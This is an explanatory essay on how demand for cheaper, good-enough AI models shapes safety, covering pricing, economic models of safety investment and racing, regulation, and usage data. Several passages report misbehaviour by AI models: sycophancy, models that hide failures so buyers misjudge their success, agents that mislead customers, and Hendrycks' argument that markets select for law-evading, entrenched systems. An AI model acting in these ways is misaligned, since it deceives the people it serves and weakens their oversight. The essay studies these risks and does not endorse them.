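# How Demand for Cheaper, Good-Enough AI Models Affects Safety

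## How buyers choose a model and what could spread as a result

Large language models are AI systems that take in text and produce text, such as answers, summaries, program code or commands to other software. A few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete to sell the most capable models available at a given time, known as frontier models. Many tasks do not need that much capability. A shop that sorts customer emails into six folders needs a model that picks the right folder nearly every time, and gains little if the model can also do research mathematics. The shop can use an adequate model, meaning one below the frontier that meets a buyer's quality requirement for a task at lower cost or with less delay.

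Demand for good-enough models determines which models do most of the world's AI work, and therefore which model behaviors people encounter. It also determines which developers earn the revenue, and therefore whether a developer recoups any of the money, computing power or time it spends on making a model safer. Both effects could be good or bad for safety, depending on what buyers notice and what they will pay for.

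### How developers sell models

Business customers mostly pay by the token, a unit of text that comes to about three-quarters of an English word. They are billed for both the request they send and the model's reply. Tokens that a model writes cost more than tokens it reads because it reads a request in one pass but writes its reply step by step (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Some models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that too, so a task can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

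Most large developers sell a range of models at different prices. The table gives list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for the newest model, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column shows the cost of one request with 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | One request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $0.009 |
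| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.036 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.072 |

Customers also pay more for speed. A customer who can wait for a batch of answers pays half the list price, and one who wants Opus 5.5 in its fast mode pays double. Fast Opus 5.5 then costs the same as Fable 5.2 at ordinary speed, so a customer can spend the same amount on faster answers or on a more capable model. For most everyday coding and office work, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 rather than the top of its range.

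*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) offers an explanation for why a developer would sell cheaper alternatives to its own best model. Customers differ in how much an accurate answer is worth to them, and the seller cannot tell which customers value it most. A single high price would drive away customers who only want to sort email, while a single low price would charge a hospital less than it is willing to pay. With a well-designed menu of versions and token packages, customers choose the options meant for them. The analysis assumes a single seller, so it explains why tiers exist better than it explains how high prices are in a crowded market.

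Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or change the model. Companies called inference providers run these models on their own computers and sell access. Demirer and colleagues counted more than twenty such hosts for some models. The hosts all offer the same thing and compete on price, delay and reliability, which pushes prices far below those of closed models. This competition also divides responsibility. The developer trained the model, but the host decides which filters to put around it, and a customer who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to drop its refusals.

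Chat subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra question costs them nothing until they reach their plan's usage limit. They therefore have little reason to pick a cheaper model, but the company has a good reason to, because it pays for the computing.

### The buyer's rule

A buyer who cares only about his own gain should take the model with the highest value of

(task value × chance of success) − cost.

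In a hypothetical example of the rule, a cheap model succeeds 90% of the time and costs $0.01 per call, while a frontier model succeeds 95% of the time and costs $0.10. On a task worth $1, the cheap model yields $0.90 − $0.01 = $0.89 on average and the frontier model yields $0.95 − $0.10 = $0.85, so the buyer chooses the cheap one. The frontier model costs $0.09 more per call and succeeds five percentage points more often, so it is the better choice only when the task is worth more than $0.09 ÷ 0.05 = $1.80.

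The break-even value depends heavily on how difficult the task is. The buyer would switch at $0.18 if the cheap model succeeded only 45% of the time, and would never switch if both models succeeded equally often.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) give a fuller version of the rule in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, adding the dollar cost of mistakes, delays and refusals to answer to the price of tokens. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length were the better buy once a mistake cost more than one cent. That threshold rose to $10 when they priced waiting at $10 a minute. They conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available, since errors cost much more than tokens. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study modeling AI adoption in information systems and security operations, likewise finds that accuracy and the cost of correcting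 errors matter more than the AI model's price.

These results are evidence against the view that the cheapest model will simply take the market. They are not conclusive, because Zellinger and Thomson chose hard questions, which weaker models often get wrong, and much commercial work is more like sorting emails. The choice of model also depends on whether the buyer can spot a failure. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures models by the expected cost of obtaining one correct output. If the buyer can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and try again, and each try is independent, the invented cheap model delivers a correct answer for about 1.1 cents and the frontier model for about 10.5 cents. The cheap model is then the better choice however much the task is worth. Code with good automatic tests comes close to meeting these conditions, but legal advice is far from meeting them.

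Now suppose that each call to the cheap model, and only the cheap model, does an expected $0.10 of harm to somebody other than the buyer. For example, one call in ten thousand might help a fraudster take $1,000 from a stranger. On the $1 task, the cheap model's total benefit, counting the harm to others, drops to $0.79, below the frontier model's $0.85. The buyer still chooses the cheap model because he bears none of the harm. If a court or a regulator makes him pay for all of it, he prefers the frontier model at every task value. If he pays for half, the break-even task value falls from $1.80 to $0.80.

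Real buyers usually bear some fraction of the harm from a model's errors, and that fraction can be tiny. Zellinger and Thomson estimate what a wrong diagnosis costs whoever deploys a medical AI system by multiplying a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. Their inputs imply a chance of about one in 1,500, which gives a cost of $333 per error. The harm to the patient can be far greater, but the deployer's cost is low because so few errors lead to lawsuits.

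### Three things that people call safety

Arguments about whether the market rewards safety often go wrong because "safety" can mean reliability for the buyer, protection of third parties, or the model's dispositions (its stable behavioral tendencies).

The buyer's rule already includes reliability, as the chance of success. A model that invents citations or deletes the wrong files costs its buyer money, so even without regulation the buyer has good reason to pay for one that makes fewer such mistakes.

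Protecting third parties depends largely on safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, which are meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. These can look like a defect to an honest buyer. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models when its safeguards flag them, and Anthropic asks customers whose legitimate work suffers to apply for looser settings. A vaccine researcher can get a weaker answer because of a policy meant to make a bioweapon attack on others less likely. She may approve of the policy and still prefer a competitor without it when she is busy. Buyers have a selfish reason to pay for this protection only to the extent that harm to others would also hurt them through the law, their insurers or their reputation.

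Buyers' preferences favour some safe dispositions but not others. Buyers want an agent that stays within its instructions, at least when straying would damage their own systems. They may object less to an agent that misleads customers to the buyer's benefit, and they may enjoy sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user.

A model's dispositions can also lead the buyer's rule to the wrong choice, because he applies it to the success rate he perceives. Suppose the cheap model succeeds 80% of the time but presents half of its failures so smoothly that the buyer mistakes them for successes and perceives a 90% success rate. He should switch to the frontier model for any task worth more than $0.60, but he keeps buying the cheap one for tasks worth up to $1.80.

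### Selection and transmission

A disposition can become more common because models that have it gain use, which is selection, or because models acquire it through training, which is transmission. The Price equation, which the theorist George Price devised for evolutionary biology around 1970, separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

In this equation, z is a model's score on some trait, w is the factor by which its use grows over a period, and a bar marks an average weighted by each model's initial share of use. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive when models with higher scores grow faster. The second is transmission, the change in each model's score, weighted by share and growth. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) uses this form, with the average growth factor w̄ moved to the left.

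In an invented example, Model A has a safety score of 0.9, holds 60% of use and grows by a factor of 1.2. Model B is cheaper, scores 0.5, holds 40% of use and doubles. The starting average safety score, weighted by use, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and average growth is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.52. The covariance between safety score and growth is −0.077, so selection changes the average score by −0.077 ÷ 1.52, or about −0.05. The average falls to roughly 0.69 because B's share of use rises from 40% to 53%, although neither model has changed.

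Suppose B's developer also imitates A during the period and raises B's score to 0.7. Transmission then adds 0.4 × 2.0 × 0.2 ÷ 1.52, or about 0.105, and the average ends near 0.79, higher than it began. A rise in B's score from 0.5 to about 0.6 would have cancelled the selection effect. Transmission can also lower the average, if A's developer sees B's growth and cuts its own safeguards to match. How much passes from one model to another is an empirical question about training.

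Total harm can also grow while the average safety score improves. If one minus the safety score is the share of replies that are harmful, the market with imitation produces 20% more harmful replies than before, because total use has grown by half.

Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. It also does not show why a trait is associated with growth. B grew because it was cheap, but it also had a low safety score, and that is enough to make the covariance between safety and growth negative.

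Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an effect of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of twenty AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Every agent earned 100 units of play money for any answer to an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Wrong answers cost 500 units in one market and nothing in the other, where each token written cost one unit instead. Reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced the prompts of agents that went bankrupt. No agent knew the rules or received feedback.

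After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell there even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In a third set of runs, the researchers replaced agents at random, so only the rewording of prompts could change accuracy. It drifted up to 67%, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance.

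Buyers in this toy market paid full price for wrong answers, which few real customers would do for long. The result therefore applies best to qualities that buyers do not check, probably including harm to strangers. It applies only if those qualities are linked to how cheap a model is, as accuracy was linked to token use here.

### Does the market breed bad traits or good ones?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, makes the pessimistic case. He starts from biologists' three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. AI development meets all three, since there are many models, developers build new ones from old ones, and firms copy whatever sells. Hendrycks argues that the traits that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning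 that they help a system propagate at the expense of others, with or without any intent. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better for its owner. A model that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful. A system that has become part of a company's daily operations is hard to switch off, so it stays in use.

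The economist Tyler Cowen takes a much milder view in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. When he buys a model, he helps it "reproduce", because the developer earns revenue, makes more of what sold, and attracts other customers. But he buys it only if it pleases him. Cowen contrasts this with human mating, where a taste for unfaithful men can spread through equally unfaithful sons even though it makes the women who have it worse off. He sees no similar effect among AI consumers and calls the selection pressures "relatively benign". He makes an exception for the military, which values extreme obedience and will pay for models that help kill people. He thinks the danger there comes from evil or badly mistaken humans giving the orders, and he suggests that a larger consumer sector might serve as a counterweight.

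In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, an argument missing from Cowen's post. Breeders can choose docile animals, they argue, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeders, arguing that people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, which may be far from what they would choose for safety.

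The breeding comparison seems right for today's market, since a person or a company makes nearly every purchase. But a buyer's choice can also hurt people who had no part in it, such as a neighbour bitten by the dog. Cowen's argument is strong for reliability, where a bad choice hurts the buyer, but weak for harm to third parties, which he considers only in the military case. Such harm can also come from ordinary businesses, since a marketing firm can be happy with a model that writes excellent spam. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect some pressure towards weak constraints, but he does not estimate its strength, and a firm whose agent breaks the law also risks fines and lost customers. His main historical evidence is the move from transparent programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to opaque neural networks, which shows developers giving up one safety property for performance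 but does not show customers choosing selfish systems.

Hendrycks and Cowen agree about sycophancy. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that training on human approval could reward models for telling users what they want to hear. In his post, Cowen lists both sycophancy and usefulness as things consumers select for, and says both already show up in the data.

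## What economic models predict about safety spending

Hendrycks and Cowen disagree partly because neither spells out who pays for safety and who gains from it. Economists spell this out in formal models, which assume that every buyer and seller chooses what benefits them most and then work out the result. The models below show what would have to be true for today's market to reward safety, but they cannot measure how strongly it does.

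### When buyers cannot tell safe from unsafe

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can lose its good products when only the sellers know which ones are good. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons", American slang for a car whose faults the buyer discovers after the sale. His reasoning also applies to AI models if buyers cannot check how safe they are.

Suppose a safe model is worth $10 to a buyer and costs its seller $8 to supply. An unsafe model does the same work and costs only $3 to supply, but it causes problems that cost the buyer $6 on average, so it is worth only $4. The two kinds are equally common, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer will therefore pay at most $7, the average value. Safe sellers would lose at least $1 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers then realize that every remaining model is unsafe and will pay at most $4. A buyer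 willing to pay $9 for a safe model cannot find one, even though the sale would leave both sides $1 better off. Safe sellers would have stayed if they had made up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average value would then have been high enough to cover their $8 cost.

Credible certification reverses this. Buyers will pay up to $10 for a model they know to be safe, so a safe seller can afford to spend up to $2 proving it. But an unsafe seller has even more to gain from a false certificate, which could raise its best possible profit from $1 to $7.

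Even an imperfect test can keep safe sellers in business. Suppose it is free and passes every safe model along with a fraction f of the unsafe ones. A certified model is then worth (10 + 4f) ÷ (1 + f) dollars on average, which is above $8 when f is below one half. The test therefore only has to catch slightly more than half of the unsafe models.

Testers also need an incentive to do their job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that governments license to check AI companies. Each regulator either pays for good detection tools or saves the money and catches nothing, and companies see which it has done before they decide how careful to be. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because a good regulator deters unsafe behavior, so it finds no violations and earns no bounty. Paying every regulator except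 those that miss violations they should have found works better, but the government must be able to discover the misses itself.

### When businesses pay for their model's accidents

Akerlof's sellers have a car of fixed quality, whereas AI developers choose how much to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out that choice for a supply chain. One provider sells access to its model to m businesses that compete with each other. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses reputation or pays a penalty. The events happen in this order:

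1. The provider decides how many safety training examples to collect, n.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each client decides how many further examples to collect for its own product, k.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone in the model anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards. Accidents add b/N^β to a client's cost for each unit it sells, where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its product. The constant b sets the size of the accident costs, and β sets how quickly they fall as data accumulates. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident costs.

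The effective amount of data for each client is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of the client's own examples and n is the number of the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data suits each client less well than the client's own. With ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are only as useful to a client as 100 of its own, but they help every client at once.

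#### Why the clients spend more than their industry would like

Let A be the rate at which a client's profit rises as its cost per unit falls, and let λ be the price of one more example. The client keeps collecting until the next example saves it exactly what it costs:

βAb/N^(β+1) = λ, which gives N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A client with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. That part of the gain counts in A, but it would not count for an industry that chose its safety spending jointly, since one member's gain is another's loss. Tsoy's formulas imply that a client's private gain exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

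(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ),

where γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the clients' products are. With five clients and γ = 0.8, the factor is 4.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.7. Put another way, of every $4.40 that a client gains by making its product safer, $3.20 comes out of its four rivals' profits and $1.20 is new profit for the industry. When β is 1, the amount of data grows with the square root of the gain. Each product therefore has about 1.9 times as much safety data behind it as would maximize the industry's profit, and roughly half the accident costs.

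This is "too much" safety only from the industry's point of view. Using the same numbers but also counting consumers' gains from the products, Tsoy finds that the clients overshoot the best level by only about 9%. This calculation leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers directly.

#### Why the provider can spend too little

As long as the clients collect some data of their own, they aim for the same total N whatever the provider does. If the provider supplies the equivalent of one more client example, all m clients can each buy one fewer and save λ. The provider and clients together would do best if the provider kept collecting until those savings equalled its own price per example, λₚ:

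mλρn^(ρ−1) = λₚ, which gives n = (mρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

The provider receives only part of the savings because it bargains over fees after it has already spent the money. With half the bargaining power, it gets half of what its work is worth to each client. If clients pay by subscription, this halves the left side of the condition, and with ρ = 0.5 the provider's investment falls to 0.5², or about a quarter of the joint optimum. If they pay by the token, as most business customers do, investment in the same example falls to about an eighth. A per-token fee makes a client less competitive, so each dollar the provider collects costs the client about $1.41, and the two settle on lower fees.

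The shortfall wastes money before it reduces safety. Suppose an example costs a client $40 and the provider $1. The joint optimum is then 10,000 provider examples, but a provider funded by subscription fees collects only 2,500, which improve safety as much as 50 client examples would, instead of 100. Each of the five clients makes up the missing 50 itself, so together they spend $10,000 to reach the same level of safety that the provider could have supplied for another $7,500.

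If clients instead do no safety work of their own, the accident rate depends entirely on the provider. With subscription fees and the numbers above, the provider would spend more on safety than the industry's profit alone justifies, but about 30% less than is justified when consumers' gains are also counted.

Competition can also reduce safety overall, even though it pushes each client above the level the industry prefers. With more rivals, each client makes fewer sales and less profit, so it saves less by preventing accidents. At γ = 0.8, going from two clients to five cuts the safety data behind each product by about 20%, if clients still collect some of their own. With enough clients the effect can reverse, because a provider that serves a bigger industry has more reason to invest.

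#### What Tsoy leaves out

Tsoy's results apply to fairly small, frequent accidents such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which more training data reduces at a predictable rate. They do not cover catastrophes. The model also assumes that safety work never makes a product less useful, which rules out cases like the vaccine researcher's, where a client would have a reason to want less safety.

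Tsoy's main analysis covers a single provider. In a sketch of a market with several, Tsoy finds that fees fall and safety investment stays the same, but only if clients find it costly to switch. Otherwise, providers undercut one another until they earn nothing from serving clients. The assumption that switching is costly fits poorly with a market for good-enough models, where easy switching is much of the appeal. A client that uses a free open-weight model will probably also have less safety data in total, because no provider is adding to it.

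Finally, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It invests only because clients who expect fewer accidents will pay higher fees.

### When cutting safety wins a prize

Race models assume that a developer gets ahead by neglecting safety, whereas the clients in Tsoy's model lose money by doing so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes n teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

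The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which the model represents as enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two sides balance when

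se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

With μ and e back at 1, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five if every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then knows how large its lead is and is only as careful as that lead allows. More teams usually increase the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

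Sharing the prize increases safety for the same reason that lower enmity does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If e = 1, everyone's capability is public, and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader's safety level is 0.3. It rises to 0.48 if the teams pledge half the prize to good causes and value donated money 60% as much as money they keep.

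#### Cheaper computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe, and a disaster hurts every developer.

The effect of more expensive computing power on safety depends on whether safety keeps up as developers use more of it. If a developer multiplies the computing power it uses for both safety and performance by c, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of c^(α−θβ). Here α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With α = β = 0.5, doubling the computing power cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by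 about 16% if θ = 1.5 and raises them by about 19% if θ = 0.5. For identical developers, more expensive computing power therefore improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

A very large subsidy to one developer makes the outcome almost certainly safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. A modest subsidy can do harm, even if the recipient takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model at many test points and did not prove that they always hold.

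#### A prize for speed and a risk that everyone shares

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates two reasons why developers might go too fast. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research, and going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain, and a laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

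Gan asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough to make up for the later payoff. A laboratory acting alone needs 0.75%, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The prize raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%.

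In the main scenario, the three racing laboratories cross the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the common-rule pace, the chance falls to 57%, since its rivals slow much less. Forcing all three to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance to 54%, but they respond by racing harder. For this reason, Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race.

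These figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, and the prize accounts for 44% of the gap on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

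Race models also largely leave out everyday purchases. In Gan's model, customers' payments do not enter the laboratories' objective. Demand for good-enough models could still matter by reducing the prize for arriving first, since the first developer wins less business if many buyers are content with last year's capability at a lower price. When Gan makes the prize half as sensitive to arrival time, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. This is the best theoretical argument that good-enough demand could make frontier development safer. It fails if developers race for reasons other than sales, such as military advantage or the hope that AI will speed up their own research.

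### Uneven standards and weak rules

A developer can also gain when its competitors face stricter safety standards. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) compares an established company with a newcomer. The established company faces more scrutiny from the public and regulators, so its model must meet a stricter safety standard to avoid damage to its reputation. Both companies train a linear regression, a simple statistical model, and decide how to divide their training examples between those labeled for performance and those labeled for safety. The two goals conflict, so each safety example pulls the model away from its best performance.

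A newcomer that faces no safety standard needs only a finite amount of data to match an established company's performance, even when the established company has unlimited data. This is because the established company gives up some performance to meet its safety standard, and more data cannot recover it.

With finite data, the amount the newcomer needs grows more and more slowly as its competitor gets larger. In settings based on language models, it grows at first in proportion to the competitor's data, then with its 0.75th power, and finally not at all. In the middle range, if the competitor collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only eight times as much. The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards converge. Each halving of the gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight at first, and later by about 15.

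Jagadeesan and colleagues see this partly as good news because it makes a market harder to monopolize. It is also a safety concern, because it lets sellers of cheaper models catch up without any technical advance. The less safety and performance conflict, the more data a newcomer needs and the less it gains from a looser standard.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that weak regulation of the businesses that offer models to customers can make products less safe. In their economic model, a general-purpose developer first brings an AI model to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

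An invented example, using the formulas from the simplest version of the model, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the two split revenue equally, each earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and raising safety by x costs whoever does it 0.5x². Without regulation, each contributes one unit, so the product's safety level is 2 and each earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, below its current level of 2. The developer responds by contributing nothing, leaving the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The developer's profit rises to 1.8, the specialist's falls to 0.18, and the product drops from 2 to 1.8.

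A rule that covers both the developer and the specialist avoids the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 1.1 and the finished product must reach 2.3, the developer earns about 1.7 and the specialist about 1.6. Both earn more than they would without the rule, and the product is safer. Without the rule, each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue it brings in, so neither does enough. The rule lets each count on the other to do more.

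In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for downstream businesses never reduces anyone's safety investment, though a strict one can make those businesses stop using AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and bargaining. Both models still support setting a standard for the developer as well as for downstream businesses. In Tsoy's model, a moderate standard for the developer brings its safety spending closer to the joint optimum.

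### When rival biases cancel out

Competition might also protect users from models that have the wrong goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each biased towards the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it.

Suppose that drug X would do a patient 8 units of good and drug Y would do 6. Each drug's maker has a system that adds 4 to the score of its own drug. The system from X's maker scores X at 12 and Y at 6. The system from Y's maker scores X at 8 and Y at 10, so it ranks the worse drug first. The two systems' average scores are 10 for X and 8 for Y, which is the patient's benefit plus 2 in each case. The average therefore matches the doctor's goal, although neither system does on its own. The general condition is that some weighted average of the systems'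 goals is close to the user's goal plus a constant. In mathematical terms, the user's goal lies near the "convex hull" of the systems' goals.

The condition helps because any company can switch to honest advice. Suppose the companies' strategies leave the doctor worse off than an honest adviser would. If one company switched to completely honest advice, she would choose the best drug, no matter which company switched. Since the average of the companies' goals matches hers, that outcome would be better for the companies on average, so at least one would gain by switching. The original strategies would therefore not be stable. If the average matches her goal only to within ε, she can lose at most 2ε.

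This argument assumes that an honest adviser could tell the doctor everything she needs to choose correctly. Collina and colleagues drop that assumption in another version, which is closer to how businesses buy AI. The user tries all the systems, then chooses only the one that serves her best. She again does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system, but she must be able to judge how well each one serves her.

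The researchers also tested whether a mixture of models can match a person's goals better than any single model. On survey questions about public opinion, a weighted combination of language models' answers came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did. The test supports the condition, but because the researchers chose the weights to fit people's answers, it does not show that competition would deliver the benefit.

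The condition fails when the biases all point the same way. If both drug companies want the doctor to prescribe something when the patient only needs rest, no average of their goals matches hers. Sycophancy could be such a bias if flattery increases every developer's sales. Models that copy one another would also have fewer differences to cancel out. The theorem protects only the user, and a fraudster who can choose among many models also gets one that serves him well.

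### Who bears the harm, and who can see it coming

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in whether they assume that the person choosing the model bears the harm it does, and whether they assume he can tell in advance how much harm to expect. In Tsoy's model, clients bear the harm from their accidents and know how extra safety data reduces them. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user suffers from bad advice and can compare advisers. Akerlof's buyers bear the harm but cannot judge it in advance. In the race models, most of the danger that a developer creates falls on others.

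The lemons example can show how demanding these assumptions are. Competition drives prices down to cost, so a safe model sells for $8 and an unsafe one for $3. Suppose buyers can tell them apart perfectly, but part of the $6 of harm from an unsafe model falls on strangers. The safe model costs $5 more, so a selfish buyer chooses it only if at least $5 of the harm would fall on him. If he would bear only $4, he buys the unsafe model even with a perfect safety label, and strangers bear the other $2.

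Making the seller pay would solve both problems, because the seller already knows which kind of model it has. With the full $6 added to its costs, an unsafe model would cost $9 to supply and a safe one $8, so the safe seller could charge less even if no buyer could tell the difference.

Within a supply chain, it may matter less which company is legally responsible. Tsoy finds that shifting part of the existing liability from clients to the provider changes neither safety investment nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. New liability for harm that neither paid for before does change safety investment, and usually raises it when extra safety work can prevent most of that harm.

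In the lemons example, liability works only if sellers expect to pay for at least five-sixths of the harm. On the malpractice figures Zellinger and Thomson used, lawsuits are far too rare to reach that share unless the payouts are enormous. No developer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Gan considers.

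## What prices and usage records show

Demirer and colleagues assembled the most detailed records of which AI models buyers choose. Most came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account, for a fee of about 5%. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, and the researchers collected those figures up to December 2025. A second set, from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, covers individual firms' daily use from July 2023 to June 2025.

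The researchers measured capability with the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The index covers the models that handled 87% of OpenRouter's tokens. It is only a rough guide to a model's value to buyers, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 may be worth more or less to them than a rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

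### A thousandfold fall in price

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model on sale for about a year from early 2023. Two years later, buyers could get a model with the same score for about a thousandth of the price, equivalent to the price halving every ten weeks. Demirer and two of his co-authors compare this with older technologies in a 2026 version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, excerpted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Long-distance calls took 15 years to become 90% cheaper after the United States deregulated telecommunications. The economists say AI prices fell faster because developers learned to get the same capability from smaller models, hardware and the software that runs models improved, and sellers competed.

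Models with the same score can differ in price by a factor of a hundred. Much of the difference depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score and similar features. At that discount, the open-weight equivalent of a closed model priced at $2 per million tokens would cost about 26 cents.

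Most buyers turned this discount down. Open-weight models handled about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, puts their share at about a third in late 2025. Its introduction puts the share below 30% throughout, but its weekly chart shows the share rising from 25% in January to 45% in August before falling back.

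The open-weight share fell after August largely because of Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model that xAI sold as a fast and cheap alternative for programmers. The coding app Roo Code offered it free. Some of the buyers who passed over open-weight models were therefore choosing a cheap closed model, so a low open-weight share does not mean that buyers wanted frontier models.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, they found that closed models had about 80% of use and cost six times as much as open ones on average, and estimated that a better allocation would save buyers about $25 billion a year. That estimate depends on open-weight models being as good as their scores suggest, which *How far behind are open models?* gives reason to doubt. Open models trailed the best closed ones by four to six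 months on nine public tests, but by eight to ten months on eight tests with private questions. Buyers who paid more for the same public score may therefore have been getting a better model. They may also have been paying for a familiar brand, customer support or stronger privacy, and the usage records don't show why they paid more.

### Below the frontier, but moving up

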